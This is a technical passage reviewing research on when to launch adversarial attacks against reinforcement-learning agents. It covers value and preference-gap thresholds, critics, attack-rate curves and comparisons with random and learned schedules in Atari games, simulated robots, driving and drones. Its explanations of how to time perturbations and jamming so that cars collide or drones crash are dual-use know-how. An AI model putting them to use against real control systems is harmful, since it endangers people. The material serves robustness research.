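Perturbing whenever V is above 60 would target the steady runner and achieve little. Perturbing whenever V is below 60 would include the stumbling robot, but would also waste perturbations on the one that will fall anyway. The best moment to attack has an intermediate V, which a single threshold can't isolate. The attacker could add a lower limit, but would have to know the task well enough to set it.

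A low V also limits the damage an attack can do in tasks where rewards are never negative. The return can't fall below zero, so an attack can't take away more than V. This limit doesn't apply when rewards can be negative, as in Ant, where some of the attacks by Xiong and colleagues pushed the total reward below zero.

Even within one task, the level of V depends on how the designer sets the rewards. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. With γ = 0.99, this raises V by 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 in every state. Every action value also rises by 10, so the best policy and the Q-gap stay the same. But a threshold of 1.4 on V that used to select a few steps may now select all of them.

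### Two states with the same value

Choosing the right direction does not remove the main weakness of these triggers. Consider two states, each with two actions, left and right. In the harmless state, both actions lead to a return of 10. In the dangerous state, left leads to 10 and right leads to 0, and the victim always chooses left. Since V is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action,

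V(harmless) = 10 and V(dangerous) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

V is equal in the two states, so any threshold on it selects both or neither, whether the attacker prefers high or low values. The Q-gap is 0 in the harmless state and 10 in the dangerous one. If the attacker can force the victim to go right, the one-step loss (the expected return lost through a single forced mistake) equals the Q-gap in each state.

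Researchers outside the attack literature use the term "criticality" for the quantity that V does not measure. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as how much the expected return varies across the available actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmless state has a criticality of 0 because both actions give the same return, however high that return is.

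*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead defines criticality as the expected drop in discounted return when random actions replace the agent's own for n steps. With n = 1 and both actions equally likely, the drop is 0 in the harmless state and 5 in the dangerous one. With a larger n, the drop also includes the damage from several wrong actions in a row, which the Q-gap does not measure.

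Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that calculates the two kinds of information separately. One branch estimates the state value and the other the advantage of each action,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is how much better or worse it is to take that action than to follow the policy. The network then combines the branches into action values. Subtracting the same V from every action value leaves the differences unchanged, so the Q-gap is also the largest advantage minus the smallest.

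Wang and colleagues examined which pixels affected each branch in Enduro, a racing game. The value branch responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch responded strongly only when a car was immediately ahead and the agent had to avoid a collision. An empty road can therefore have a high value even though steering left or right makes little difference.

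The two quantities can also differ greatly in size. In Seaquest, another Atari game, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value in a trained network was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. A 1% error in V would be 0.15, almost four times that gap. The average gap between the best and worst actions may be larger, but it can't be inferred from the level of V.

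An attacker should also be careful when reading V from such a network. The version that Wang and colleagues used subtracts the average advantage before combining the branches, so the output of the value branch equals the average of all the action values. That is 10 in the harmless state but 5 in the dangerous one, where the true V is 10. For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, the attacker gets the intended score from

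V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).

A DQN outputs a value for every action, so an attacker who uses only the maximum discards the differences between the actions' values. The state value V is more useful when action values are not available.

### Continuous actions

A controller for a simulated robot outputs a number for each joint (3 for Hopper, 17 for Humanoid) instead of choosing an action from a list. The preference gap does not work for such outputs, but V is still a single number for each observation.

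*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* suggests dividing the range of actions into a finite set and comparing their values. This is feasible for Hopper, where five settings per joint give 5³ = 125 combinations. For Humanoid, even three settings per joint give 3¹⁷, or about 129 million combinations, which the attacker would need to evaluate at every step.

How the attacker obtains V depends on the training method. PPO trains a critic that estimates V directly. TD3 trains a critic that takes an observation and an action and estimates Q(s,a). Because its policy π returns one definite action, Xiong and colleagues compute

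V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).

The attacker runs the observation through the policy to get an action, then gives both to the critic, which estimates the expected return, Q. If the policy samples its actions, the attacker can average Q over several samples.

A Q-critic also allows the attacker to estimate what a perturbation would cost. If ŝ is the altered observation, the estimated loss is

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(ŝ)).

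The critic receives the true state s both times, because the robot is still in that state when it acts on the altered observation. This difference is zero when the perturbation does no harm, so it would distinguish the harmless state from the dangerous one. But the attacker has to compute the perturbation first, so it loses the saving that a trigger on V provides.

V cannot replace Q in that calculation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) points out that V(ŝ) is the value of the state shown in the altered observation, not the value of acting on that observation in the real state. An attacker who searches for an observation with a low V might make a stable robot appear to be falling, yet the robot's response could be harmless. V can be used to time the attack, but the attacker needs another method to compute the perturbation.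 Kos and Song used FGSM on the policy's output.

### Policies without a critic

A trained agent needs only its policy to act, so its developer can deploy it without the critic. An attacker who obtains the deployed agent may then be able to read its actions or action probabilities but have no estimate of V. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) assumes an attacker with more access, who knows either the victim's action values or both its policy and its value function, depending on how the victim was trained.

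An attacker without the critic can train a new one. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which bases its attacks on PPO's critic, says that other methods would work too if one adds a critic and trains it on the agent's own experience. The policy stays fixed during this training. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the training reduces the error

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]².

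The attacker therefore needs recordings that include the rewards. He et al. assume that an attacker can typically observe them. This is easy in a game with a visible score but less certain for a robot whose reward formula only its developer knows.

An attacker may do better with a newly trained critic than with the original. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* trained a critic to estimate Q for fixed PPO policies, with an additional term that discouraged large changes in the estimate after small changes in the action. On Walker2d, perturbations computed with the original critic lowered the average return from 4,620 to 4,589, while those computed with the new critic lowered it to 914. PPO's original critic estimates only V, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment did not test the timing of attacks.

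The recordings need to include bad situations as well as good ones. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a new critic for a team of agents because the original would not be available after deployment. The agents sometimes took random actions during data collection so that the critic also learned from poor play. This matters most for the low-value rule. A competent robot rarely reaches the bad states that the attacker wants to find, so a critic trained only on its normal runs has few examples of them.

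## How does the threshold trade the number of attacks against the return lost?

Whichever score an attacker uses, the threshold determines how many steps the attacker perturbs. To see how much return each extra attack removes, researchers run several episodes at each of many thresholds and record the average attack rate and average return. They then plot return against attack rate as a curve.

With the preference gap, the timing rule does not affect the two ends of this curve. A β above 1 never triggers an attack because the gap can't exceed 1, so the victim earns its normal return. A β of 0 triggers an attack at every step, which is the uniform attack. For a useful score, the curve falls steeply at low attack rates and then levels off. If every step mattered equally and the losses were additive, the curve would be a straight line.

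### A ten-step example

In an invented episode of ten steps, a ball gradually approaches the victim's paddle. We assume that every perturbation succeeds and that the losses add up.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Loss if attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

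Four thresholds give the following results:

| β | Attacks | Attack rate | Return lost | Loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 30% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40% | 2.7 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 2.7 | 0.27 |

Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 adds two attacks and increases the loss in return by 0.7. Lowering it further to 0 adds six more attacks but doesn't increase the loss further. The timed attack therefore needs a rate of only 40% to match the uniform attack, and half that rate does about three quarters of the damage.

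The number of attacks changes only when β passes one of the scores. For example, β = 0.6 and β = 0.8 select the same three steps. The same β can also select very different shares of steps for different victims. These are two reasons to plot the return against the attack rate instead of β.

In this episode, the steps with the largest gaps also have the largest losses, so each threshold selects the most damaging set of its size, provided the losses add up. Suppose instead that steps 9 and 10 concern the same ball, worth one point, and a mistake at either step makes the victim miss it. Attacking both then reduces the return by 1.0 instead of 2.0, and an attacker with two attacks would do more damage at steps 8 and 10, which together reduce it by 1.5.

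In other tasks, one attack achieves nothing and several in a row cause a crash. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, calculate a minimum number of attacks for machines that have to keep their balance. Their attacker doesn't alter observations. It jams the link between the controller and the machine, so that the motor keeps applying its last command. Let D measure how far the machine is from balance, starting at D₀, with a crash possible only once it reaches D_crit. In a simplified (linear) model, each jammed step multiplies D by at most G², where G depends on the machine. After N jammed steps, D is at most D₀ · G^(2N), so a crash requires

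N ≥ log(D_crit / D₀) / (2 log G).

For a simulated pendulum, G is 1.22 and log(D_crit / D₀) is 3.29, which gives a minimum of 9 steps. In the full simulation, an attacker that jammed consecutive steps from the start needed 30 steps to crash at least 95% of episodes. For a victim like this, the curve stays flat until the attacker has made enough attacks, then falls. An attacker who sets the threshold slightly too high may use many attacks without causing a crash.

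### The Atari experiments

Lin and colleagues varied β for A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. For each agent and game, they found the lowest attack rate that reduced the victim's reward to its level under the uniform attack. On average, this rate was 25% of the steps.

The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong. Because A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN, Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may also be more robust. A comparison of two training methods is weak evidence for such a rule, and Qu and colleagues found a counterexample in Space Invaders. Their agent trained with A2C, a method closely related to A3C, outscored the DQN agent without an attack, but its score fell faster as they changed more pixels.

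The 25% figure depends on how much damage the uniform attack does, because a weak uniform attack is easy to match. It also depends on how much the victim can lose. In Pong the worst possible score is −21, so once the victim loses every point, further attacks can't lower its score.

Lin and colleagues could find the matching rate only after drawing the whole curve. Choosing the rate this way tends to make it too low when the averages are noisy, because one unusually bad result for the victim at a low attack rate is enough to count as a match. They don't state how many episodes they averaged for each point, so the size of this effect is unclear. They also don't list the β values, so another attacker couldn't reuse them.

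Qu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with their entropy threshold ζ*, changing four pixels in each attacked frame. They tested six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q*bert and BeamRider) and four training methods (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, another relative of A3C), with 30 independent runs per setting. Raising ζ* increases the number of attacks, the opposite of the effect of raising β.

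The victims' scores generally fell as ζ* rose, though at different points in different games. In Breakout, the PPO, A2C and ACKTR agents scored 0 once ζ* was above 0.3. In Q*bert, all four agents scored below 2,000 once it was above 0.6, and the PPO agent fell from 14,000 to 2,000. But the DQN agents' scores in Pong and Seaquest hardly changed until ζ* was close to 1.

In a Breakout test, Qu and colleagues changed only one pixel per attacked frame. Attacking six frames on average, about 1% of the average total of 535 they report, reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Attacking 27 frames also sharply reduced the PPO agent's score.

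The rules of Breakout partly explain why so few attacks were enough. The player has five lives and loses one whenever the paddle misses the ball, so a handful of well-timed mistakes can end the game. In Pong, the opponent needs 21 points to win, so an attacker would have to cause far more mistakes to produce the worst possible score, however well it timed them.

### Shorter episodes change the attack rate

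A successful attack often ends the episode early, which raises the attack rate because the number of attacks is divided by fewer steps. Suppose a normal episode lasts 500 steps and an attacker perturbs 10 of them. If the victim survives to the end, the attack rate is 2%. If it loses its last life at step 100, the same 10 attacks give a rate of 10%, so the more damaging attack looks more intensive.

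Qu and colleagues found that attacking more frames shortened the episodes in all six games. The effect was clearest in Breakout, where attacking fewer than 50 frames shortened the game considerably. They don't say whether their average of 535 frames refers to normal or attacked episodes. If it refers to attacked ones, the six frames would be an even smaller share of a normal game.

The reported attack rate also depends on how researchers average it across episodes. Suppose one attacked episode lasts 100 steps and another 900, with 10 attacks in each. The two episodes' rates are 10% and 1.1%, which average about 5.6%, but dividing all 20 attacks by all 1,000 steps gives 2%. Lin and colleagues report the average share of steps attacked in an episode, which fits the first method better, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

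Reporting the number of attacks alongside the rate avoids most of this confusion. Haroon and colleagues also report the share of jammed steps, both for all episodes and for those that ended in a crash, and the average jamming time per crash. That average leaves out failed attempts, so a method that rarely succeeds could appear to need little jamming. For instance, jamming at regular intervals failed to crash a pendulum with a conventional controller in 97% of episodes, so the jamming time in the other 3% has to be read together with the failure rate.

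### Stronger perturbations change the curve

Each curve also applies to only one kind and strength of perturbation. If each perturbation in the ten-step example succeeded half the time, β = 0.5 would still produce four attacks, but the expected loss would fall from 2.7 to 1.35.

The chance of success may also depend on the gap, since the network's outputs have to change more where the victim strongly prefers one action. Suppose perturbations succeed only 40% of the time at steps 9 and 10 but always succeed at other steps. The expected loss is then 0.4 at step 9, 0.4 at step 10 and 0.5 at step 8. Step 8 is now the best single target, but a threshold of 0.9 excludes it.

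Qu and colleagues varied the strength of the attack separately by changing between one and ten pixels in each attacked frame. Changing more pixels generally did more damage, and in most games four or fewer were enough to ruin the victim's play almost completely. Changing one pixel cut the scores of all four Breakout agents by more than half, and changing two reduced the DQN agent's score in Q*bert from 10,000 to 0. An attack rate measured with four pixels per frame therefore can't be compared directly with one measured with a single pixel.

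Strength and number can partly replace each other. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, attacked a simulated self-driving car by altering its measurements of its own movement and of nearby traffic. They trained an attacker to imitate earlier successful attacks, so it learned its timing instead of using a threshold. They limited it to Γ attacks per episode of at most 30 steps, and ε is the largest change it could make to any input value. The table gives their results for a car trained with PPO in two situations, turning left across traffic and merging from a slip road:

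| ε | Γ | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: attacks used | Merging: collisions | Merging: attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 3.53 | 16% | 3.93 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 4.82 | 53% | 6.14 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 69% | 3.45 | 8% | 3.94 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 83% | 4.35 | 46% | 6.36 |

In the left-turn task, doubling ε from 0.05 with a limit of four attacks raised the collision rate from 51% to 69%. Keeping ε at 0.05 and allowing seven attacks raised it to 67%, but used more attacks. In the merging task, a larger ε came with slightly fewer collisions, while a higher limit raised the rate considerably. The trade-off between attack strength and the number of attacks therefore differs even between two tasks in the same simulator.

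Other recent experiments vary the attack frequency directly instead of a threshold. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of robustness tests for agents, attacks agents controlling the simulated robot Ant every 50 steps at different strengths, then keeps the strength constant and varies the frequency. Performance fell as either increased, although these attacks changed the robot's actions and not its observations. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters observations with a diffusion model, an image-generating network. It reports a large loss of reward even at low attack frequencies, and the loss grows with frequency. Both experiments confirm that more frequent attacks usually do more damage, but neither tests which β or ζ* an attacker should choose.

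### Choosing a threshold

The attacker first has to decide how much an additional attack may cost. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues combine damage and cost in a measure they call attack efficiency,

AE = CR · exp(−ω · A),

where CR is the collision rate, A is the average number of attacks and ω sets the penalty for each attack. They use ω = 0.05, so one more attack is worthwhile only if it multiplies the collision rate by at least e^0.05, an increase of about 5%.

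For the left turn with ε = 0.05, this gives 0.43 with a limit of four attacks and 0.53 with a limit of seven, so the higher limit is better. With ω = 0.3 and the same attack results, the values would be 0.18 and 0.16, so the lower limit would be better. An attacker who fears detection would choose a larger ω than one who only wants to save computing time, but the formula doesn't determine what ω should be.

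Once the attacker has chosen a target rate ρ, it can set the threshold β from clean episodes, in which it doesn't attack. It records the score at every step and sets β to the (1 − ρ) quantile, so that a share ρ of the scores is at or above β. For a target of 25%, this is the 75th percentile. For entropy, where low scores trigger the attack, it would be the 25th percentile.

In the ten-step example, a target of 20% gives β = 0.9, because two of the ten gaps are at least that large. The attacker should record many episodes, since neighbouring steps have similar scores and a single episode may contain only a few important moments.

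Setting the threshold as a quantile solves the units problem described earlier, because rescaling the rewards changes the Q-gaps and the threshold by the same factor. With two actions, the softmax temperature also stops mattering, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

A threshold cannot always hit an exact target attack rate, because many steps may have the same score. If a very confident victim's rounded preference gap is 1.00 at 40% of its steps, no threshold on that gap can select just 25% of all steps. The attacker has to accept a rate of 40% or choose among the tied steps another way, such as at random.

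Setting the threshold to the average score makes the number of attacks less predictable than setting it to a quantile. Qu and colleagues used the average when they varied the number of pixels, setting ζ* to the mean entropy of all frames to compare different games and agents. In the ten-step example, the mean gap is 0.41, so the rule attacks at four steps. If nine steps had a gap of 0.9 and one had 0.1, the mean would be 0.82 and the same rule would attack at nine steps.

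Even a well-chosen quantile gives the planned attack rate only while the victim keeps meeting similar situations. The first successful perturbation may leave the paddle in an unusual position that the victim must quickly correct. Its preference gaps then rise, and the trigger fires more often than planned. If the victim can no longer reach the ball, the gaps may shrink instead.

Suppose the score reaches the threshold β on 10% of steps in clean episodes that last 500 steps, so the attacker expects 50 attacks per episode. Under attack, the score reaches β on 20% of steps, but the game ends after 150 steps. The attacker then makes 30 attacks, fewer than planned, even though the attack rate is twice the target.

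To correct for this, the attacker can run trial attacks, measure the actual rate and adjust β until the rate is close to the target. Lowering β never reduces the number of attacks on a fixed recording, but it can do so in a live episode, because an early attack may end the game before later ones become possible. Qu and colleagues still found that the number of attacked frames rose with ζ*, so this effect did not reverse the overall trend in their games.

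The attacker has to repeat these trials for every new victim. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) criticise threshold-based timing rules for needing this manual tuning. Timed attacks did poorly in tests on simulated robots by He and colleagues, who give the difficulty of finding suitable thresholds as one reason.

### A threshold is not a limit

The optimisation problem of Lin and colleagues allows at most Γ attacks in an episode, but setting β from a quantile of the scores controls only the average number. If Γ is 25 and a normal episode lasts 500 steps, the attacker would set β to select 5% of the steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of triggering an attack, the average would be 25, and about 45% of episodes would exceed the limit. To stay within the limit in about 99% of episodes, the attacker would have to aim for an average of about 16, which would usually leave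 a third of the allowed attacks unused. Real scores tend to rise and fall over several steps, so the number of attacks probably varies even more.

A counter, as in importance advising, enforces the limit on attacks, but the attacker may use them up too early. Suppose the limit Γ is 2 in the ten-step example. With β = 0.5, the attacker perturbs steps 7 and 8, which reduces the return by 0.7, and has no attacks left for steps 9 and 10. With β = 0.9, it attacks only at steps 9 and 10, which reduces the return by 2.0. The choice of threshold therefore matters more when there is a counter.

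The attacker could also adjust the threshold during the episode. If n attacks and m steps remain, it can set β to select the top fraction n/m of the clean scores. With 25 attacks for 500 steps, it starts with the top 5%. If it has used 20 attacks by step 250, it has 5 left for 250 steps and raises β to select the top 2%. If it has used only 5, it lowers β to select the top 8%. This keeps the number of attacks closer to plan, although an attack may end the episode early and make the estimate of m wrong.

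*Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) relates choosing k inputs from a stream to the secretary problem. In the original version, an employer interviews candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one before interviewing the next. To have the best chance of hiring the best of ten, the employer rejects the first three and then accepts the first candidate who is better than all the earlier ones.

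This rule would fail in the ten-step example. The largest gap in the first three steps is 0.10, so an attacker with one attack would use it at step 4, where the gap is 0.15 and the loss is 0. The rule assumes that gaps arrive in random order, but in a game they often rise steadily as a ball approaches. An attacker who has recorded clean episodes would know that gaps can reach 0.95 and would keep waiting.

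In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues instead trained an attacker whose input includes the number of attacks remaining, the victim's observation and the action the victim was about to take. It can therefore learn to wait for a better opportunity when only one attack is left. At each step it decides whether to attack and which action to aim for, and a counter blocks further attacks once the attacker has used all Γ. They report collision rates above 90% with an average of three attacks in most of their left-turn tests.

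Such an attacker may not use every attack it is allowed. In the left-turn tests in *Sharpening the Spear*, it used fewer than five of its seven attacks on average, because a collision ends the episode. In the merging tests with a limit of four, it used almost all of its attacks but caused collisions in only 8% or 16% of episodes. Γ alone therefore does not show how many attacks a collision takes.

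## Do these rules choose better moments than chance, a fixed interval or a planned schedule?

A preference rule that attacks a quarter of the steps is worth using only if it does more damage than simpler methods, such as attacking a random quarter of the steps or every fourth step. The attacker could also plan ahead, which takes more effort. To measure how much the timing contributes, an experimenter has to vary only the timing.

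### What a fair comparison needs

All schedules should use perturbations of the same kind and size, aimed at the same wrong action. Otherwise, a stronger perturbation can look like better timing. The schedules should also make the same number of attacks, or reach the same damage so that the experimenter can compare how many attacks each one needed. One schedule should pick its steps at random, to show how much damage the perturbations do without a timing rule.

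In the ten-step example with the approaching ball, the losses sum to 2.7, so a random control that makes two attacks reduces the return by 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 on average. The preference rule with β = 0.9 also makes two attacks but reduces the return by 2.0. Its timing therefore accounts for 1.46 of that reduction, and the other 0.54 would be expected from attacking at random steps.

A fixed interval is a less reliable control because the result depends on the starting step, so testing only one starting step could make the interval look useless or fairly good. Attacking every fifth step doesn't reduce the return if the attacker starts at step 1, but reduces it by 1.0 if the attacker starts at step 5. The average loss over all five starting steps is again 0.54.

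A trigger tends to attack several steps in a row, so a second random control should attack in runs of the same length. Kos and Song's test of the value rule had no such control. The experimenter should also choose every threshold on one set of episodes and measure the damage on another. Otherwise, a rule with an adjustable threshold has an advantage over one without.

Lin and colleagues compared the preference rule only with the uniform attack. Their average of 25% shows that about three quarters of the attacks in a uniform attack are unnecessary, but another way of choosing a quarter of the steps might have worked too. Suppose that each point in Pong depends on the 12 steps before the ball arrives, and that one wrong action in any of them makes the victim miss. An attacker who perturbs each step with a probability of 25%, without looking at the game, affects at least one of the 12 with probability

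1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 0.97.

The victim would lose almost every point, much as it does under the uniform attack. In a real game, the victim can often correct a single wrong move, so random attacks would probably do less damage. The experiment had no random control, so it doesn't show how much less.

The same calculation suggests testing timing rules at low attack rates, where the difference between good and random timing is much easier to measure. At 5%, the random attacker affects at least one of the 12 steps only 46% of the time, while an attacker with perfect timing still needs just one attack per point.

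### Simulating the next steps or learning when to attack

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the preference rule with two schedulers of their own. One of them, the Critical Point Attack, looks ahead. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it predicts the state M steps later if the victim acts normally, and then repeats the prediction for every possible sequence of N forced actions, where N is at most M. A formula T, written separately for each task, rates how dangerous a state is. The score of a sequence is

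|T(s′) − T(s)|,

where s is the predicted state without the attack and s′ the predicted state with it. If the score is above a threshold Δ, the attacker forces that sequence of actions. If no sequence scores that high, it waits one step and starts again. The method is therefore still a trigger, but its score is a prediction of what the attack will do.

Their other scheduler, the Antagonist Attack, is a second agent that learns when to attack. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. At each step, it outputs a number p and a target action, and it attacks if p is above 0.5 and it has attacks left. It doesn't need the formula T, but it has to train against the victim for many episodes and observe the rewards. For simulated robots, Sun and colleagues trained it on 8 million frames.

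The table shows how many attacks each method needed. In the driving simulator TORCS, Sun and colleagues divided steering into seven discrete actions so they could compute a preference gap.

| Task | Preference rule | Look-ahead | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 (9.0% of steps) | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 (4.5% of steps) | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 of 400 (20%) | 1 | not tested |

The counts for the Atari games probably refer to a single point or life. Six attacks at a rate of 9.0% imply about 67 steps, and five at 4.5% imply about 111. Both are far too short for a whole game of Pong. Sun and colleagues also say that the learned scheduler needed three steps "in one life cycle". If the counts are per point, making the agent lose all 21 points in Pong would require about 126 attacks with the preference rule and 42 with look-ahead.

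The rates of 9.0% and 4.5% are far below the 25% that papers usually quote for the preference rule. Sun and colleagues also say that the rule needs 25% of the steps on the same applications, although their own experiments found less. The 25% comes from Lin and colleagues, who averaged over several games and two training methods and did not test Breakout or TORCS. They also measured how many attacks it takes to match the uniform attack, while Sun and colleagues measured how many it takes to match look-ahead. An attacker therefore can't treat 25% as a fixed property of the rule.

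### What the extra attacks pay for

Look-ahead needs fewer attacks partly because it uses more information. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction network on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, it predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen images, because the images don't give the ball's position directly. An attacker who intercepts only images doesn't have the memory contents.

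The formula T also requires knowledge of the task. For the two Atari games, Sun and colleagues multiplied the probability that the ball gets past the paddle by the distance between the ball and the paddle. For TORCS, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road. They also tried using the reward instead, which would have worked for any task, but their predictions of it became inaccurate further into the future.

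The threshold Δ still needs tuning. Look-ahead greatly reduced the return in Pong when Δ was between 9 and 56, and in Breakout when it was between 23 and 43. If Δ is too low, the attacker accepts sequences that do little harm, and if it is too high, the attacker rarely finds a sequence that qualifies.

Look-ahead also takes more computation than the preference rule, which needs one run of the victim's network. With six actions, there are 6² = 36 two-step sequences and 6⁵ = 7,776 five-step sequences. In TORCS, where a single forced action was enough, Sun and colleagues tried 200 steering angles at each step and predicted three steps ahead for each, or about 600 predictions per step.

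The experiment does not isolate the timing either. The preference rule of Lin and colleagues always pushes the victim towards its least preferred action, while both schedulers of Sun and colleagues also choose which wrong action to force, so they could win by forcing a more damaging action at the same moment. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could choose the step with the preference rule and the action with look-ahead, then swap them. Sun and colleagues computed the perturbations for their own schedulers with Carlini and Wagner's method, but they don't state which method they used with the preference rule. They also didn't include a random schedule.

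The driving result is still hard to explain by the choice of action alone, because the difference is about 80 attacks to 1. Many of the preference rule's attacks happened on straight stretches of road, where the car could recover. In a test with a car that steered continuously, even look-ahead correctly predicted whether an attack would cause a crash only 81.5% of the time.

In Pong and Breakout, the difference is only three or four attacks, and part of it may come from planning two steps together. Sun and colleagues found that the attacker had to force at least two wrong actions to make the paddle miss the ball. Look-ahead evaluates both actions together, while the preference rule scores each step separately and so may use an attack on one step even though the neighbouring steps score below the threshold.

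The learned scheduler needed one more attack than look-ahead in both games, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its lack of task knowledge. It also worked on four simulated robots with continuous actions, needing one attack for Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah. The preference gap isn't defined for these robots. Sun and colleagues could have used a trigger on V as a baseline, but did not.

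### Attacking fewer steps can do more damage

In the workshop paper *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also studied continuous control. They criticise earlier timing rules as heuristics without a theoretical basis and propose a framework for finding the best frames to attack. They trained the timing online with the victim, using a fixed adversary, and report that the learned timing outperformed attacking on every step. Their abstract mentions neither a gap rule nor random timing as a baseline.

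An attacker can do more damage by attacking less, possibly because some perturbations accidentally help the victim. Suppose an attacker perturbs ten steps, and nine of the perturbations each lower the victim's return by 1 while the tenth raises it by 2. The uniform attack, which perturbs all ten steps, lowers the return by 7, but an attack that skips the tenth step lowers it by 9. The uniform attack is therefore not an upper limit on the damage, and a timed attack that matches it may still be far from the best schedule.

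Fan and colleagues report similar cases in *Less is More*, their 2024 study of a simulated car turning left across traffic. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes that ended in a collision, with the average number of attacks in brackets. FGSM generates all the perturbations. SAC is another general training method, like PPO and TD3, while FNI-RL is designed for safe driving.

| Victim | No attack | Random target action, every step | Learned target action, every step | Learned target action and timing |
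|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

The attacker with learned timing caused almost as many collisions as the one that attacked every step, using about a seventh as many attacks. For the PPO car, the difference between 96% and 98% could be due to chance, since a rate of 96% measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

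When Fan and colleagues replaced FGSM with a method that refines each perturbation over several rounds, the timed attack on the SAC car caused collisions in 98% of episodes with 3.4 attacks, while the uniform attack caused them in 79% with 22.8 attacks. This difference is too large to come from the choice of test episodes. But Fan and colleagues trained the two attackers separately, so one may have learned a better policy.

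The random baseline in this study chooses its target action at random and attacks at every step, so it is not a control for timing. It does show the effect of the target action. When both attackers perturbed every step, the PPO car collided in 46% of episodes with a random target and 98% with a learned one. A fair test of timing would use the learned target actions at two or three random steps. Fan and colleagues ran neither this control nor a gap rule, so their results don't show whether learned timing beats a threshold on the preference gap.

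They did include an attacker that replaces the car's action directly instead of perturbing the observation. It also learned when to attack, and it caused collisions in 94% to 100% of episodes with an average of 1.6 to 3.9 attacks. The perturbations were therefore almost as effective as full control over the chosen actions, so failed perturbations probably did not obscure much of the benefit of timing.

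The collision rates also depend on the traffic. Under the timed attacks, cars collided in 64% to 84% of episodes in lighter traffic and 88% to 98% in denser traffic. Without any attack, the PPO car collided in 32% of episodes in light traffic, so a rate of 78% under attack is an increase of 46 percentage points. A comparison between timing rules should therefore use the same traffic and report the collision rate without an attack.

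### A one-step rule against a fixed interval

Haroon and colleagues compare attackers that jam control signals instead of perturbing observations. The attackers choose only when to jam and for how long, so none can win through a stronger perturbation or a more harmful target action. This removes a major confound from the comparison.

The study compared three ways of timing the jamming. A periodic attacker ignores the machine's state and jams for four time steps at every other decision. A one-step rule predicts the state one time step ahead. If the predicted state is further from balance, the rule jams for eight steps, the maximum allowed. A DQN attacker learned when and how long to jam. The one-step rule and the DQN receive the same measurements of the machine's state, but the rule also uses the machine's equations to make its prediction.

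The one-step rule's score is the predicted increase in a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from balance. It is neither a preference gap nor a value gap, and the attacker doesn't compute it from the outputs of the victim's network. In this respect it is closer to a one-step version of Sun and colleagues' look-ahead. The experiment therefore tests the general weakness of one-step scores, but not the preference rule.

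Haroon and colleagues tested each attacker on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone, with four controllers per machine. The table gives the average jamming time per crash for the drone:

| Drone controller | Average time between control updates | Periodic | One-step rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.04 s | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.11 s | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 s |
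| Reinforcement learning | 0.21 s | 0.64 s | 1.85 s | 1.24 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.26 s | 0.92 s | 1.83 s | 0.65 s |

The learned attacker used less jamming time than the one-step rule against all four controllers. It also crashed the drone in every episode, while the one-step rule crashed the drone with the conventional controller in only 58% of episodes. On the pendulum, both needed about the same jamming time. Haroon and colleagues explain that a one-step rule is close to the best schedule for such a simple machine, whose state consists of only two numbers.

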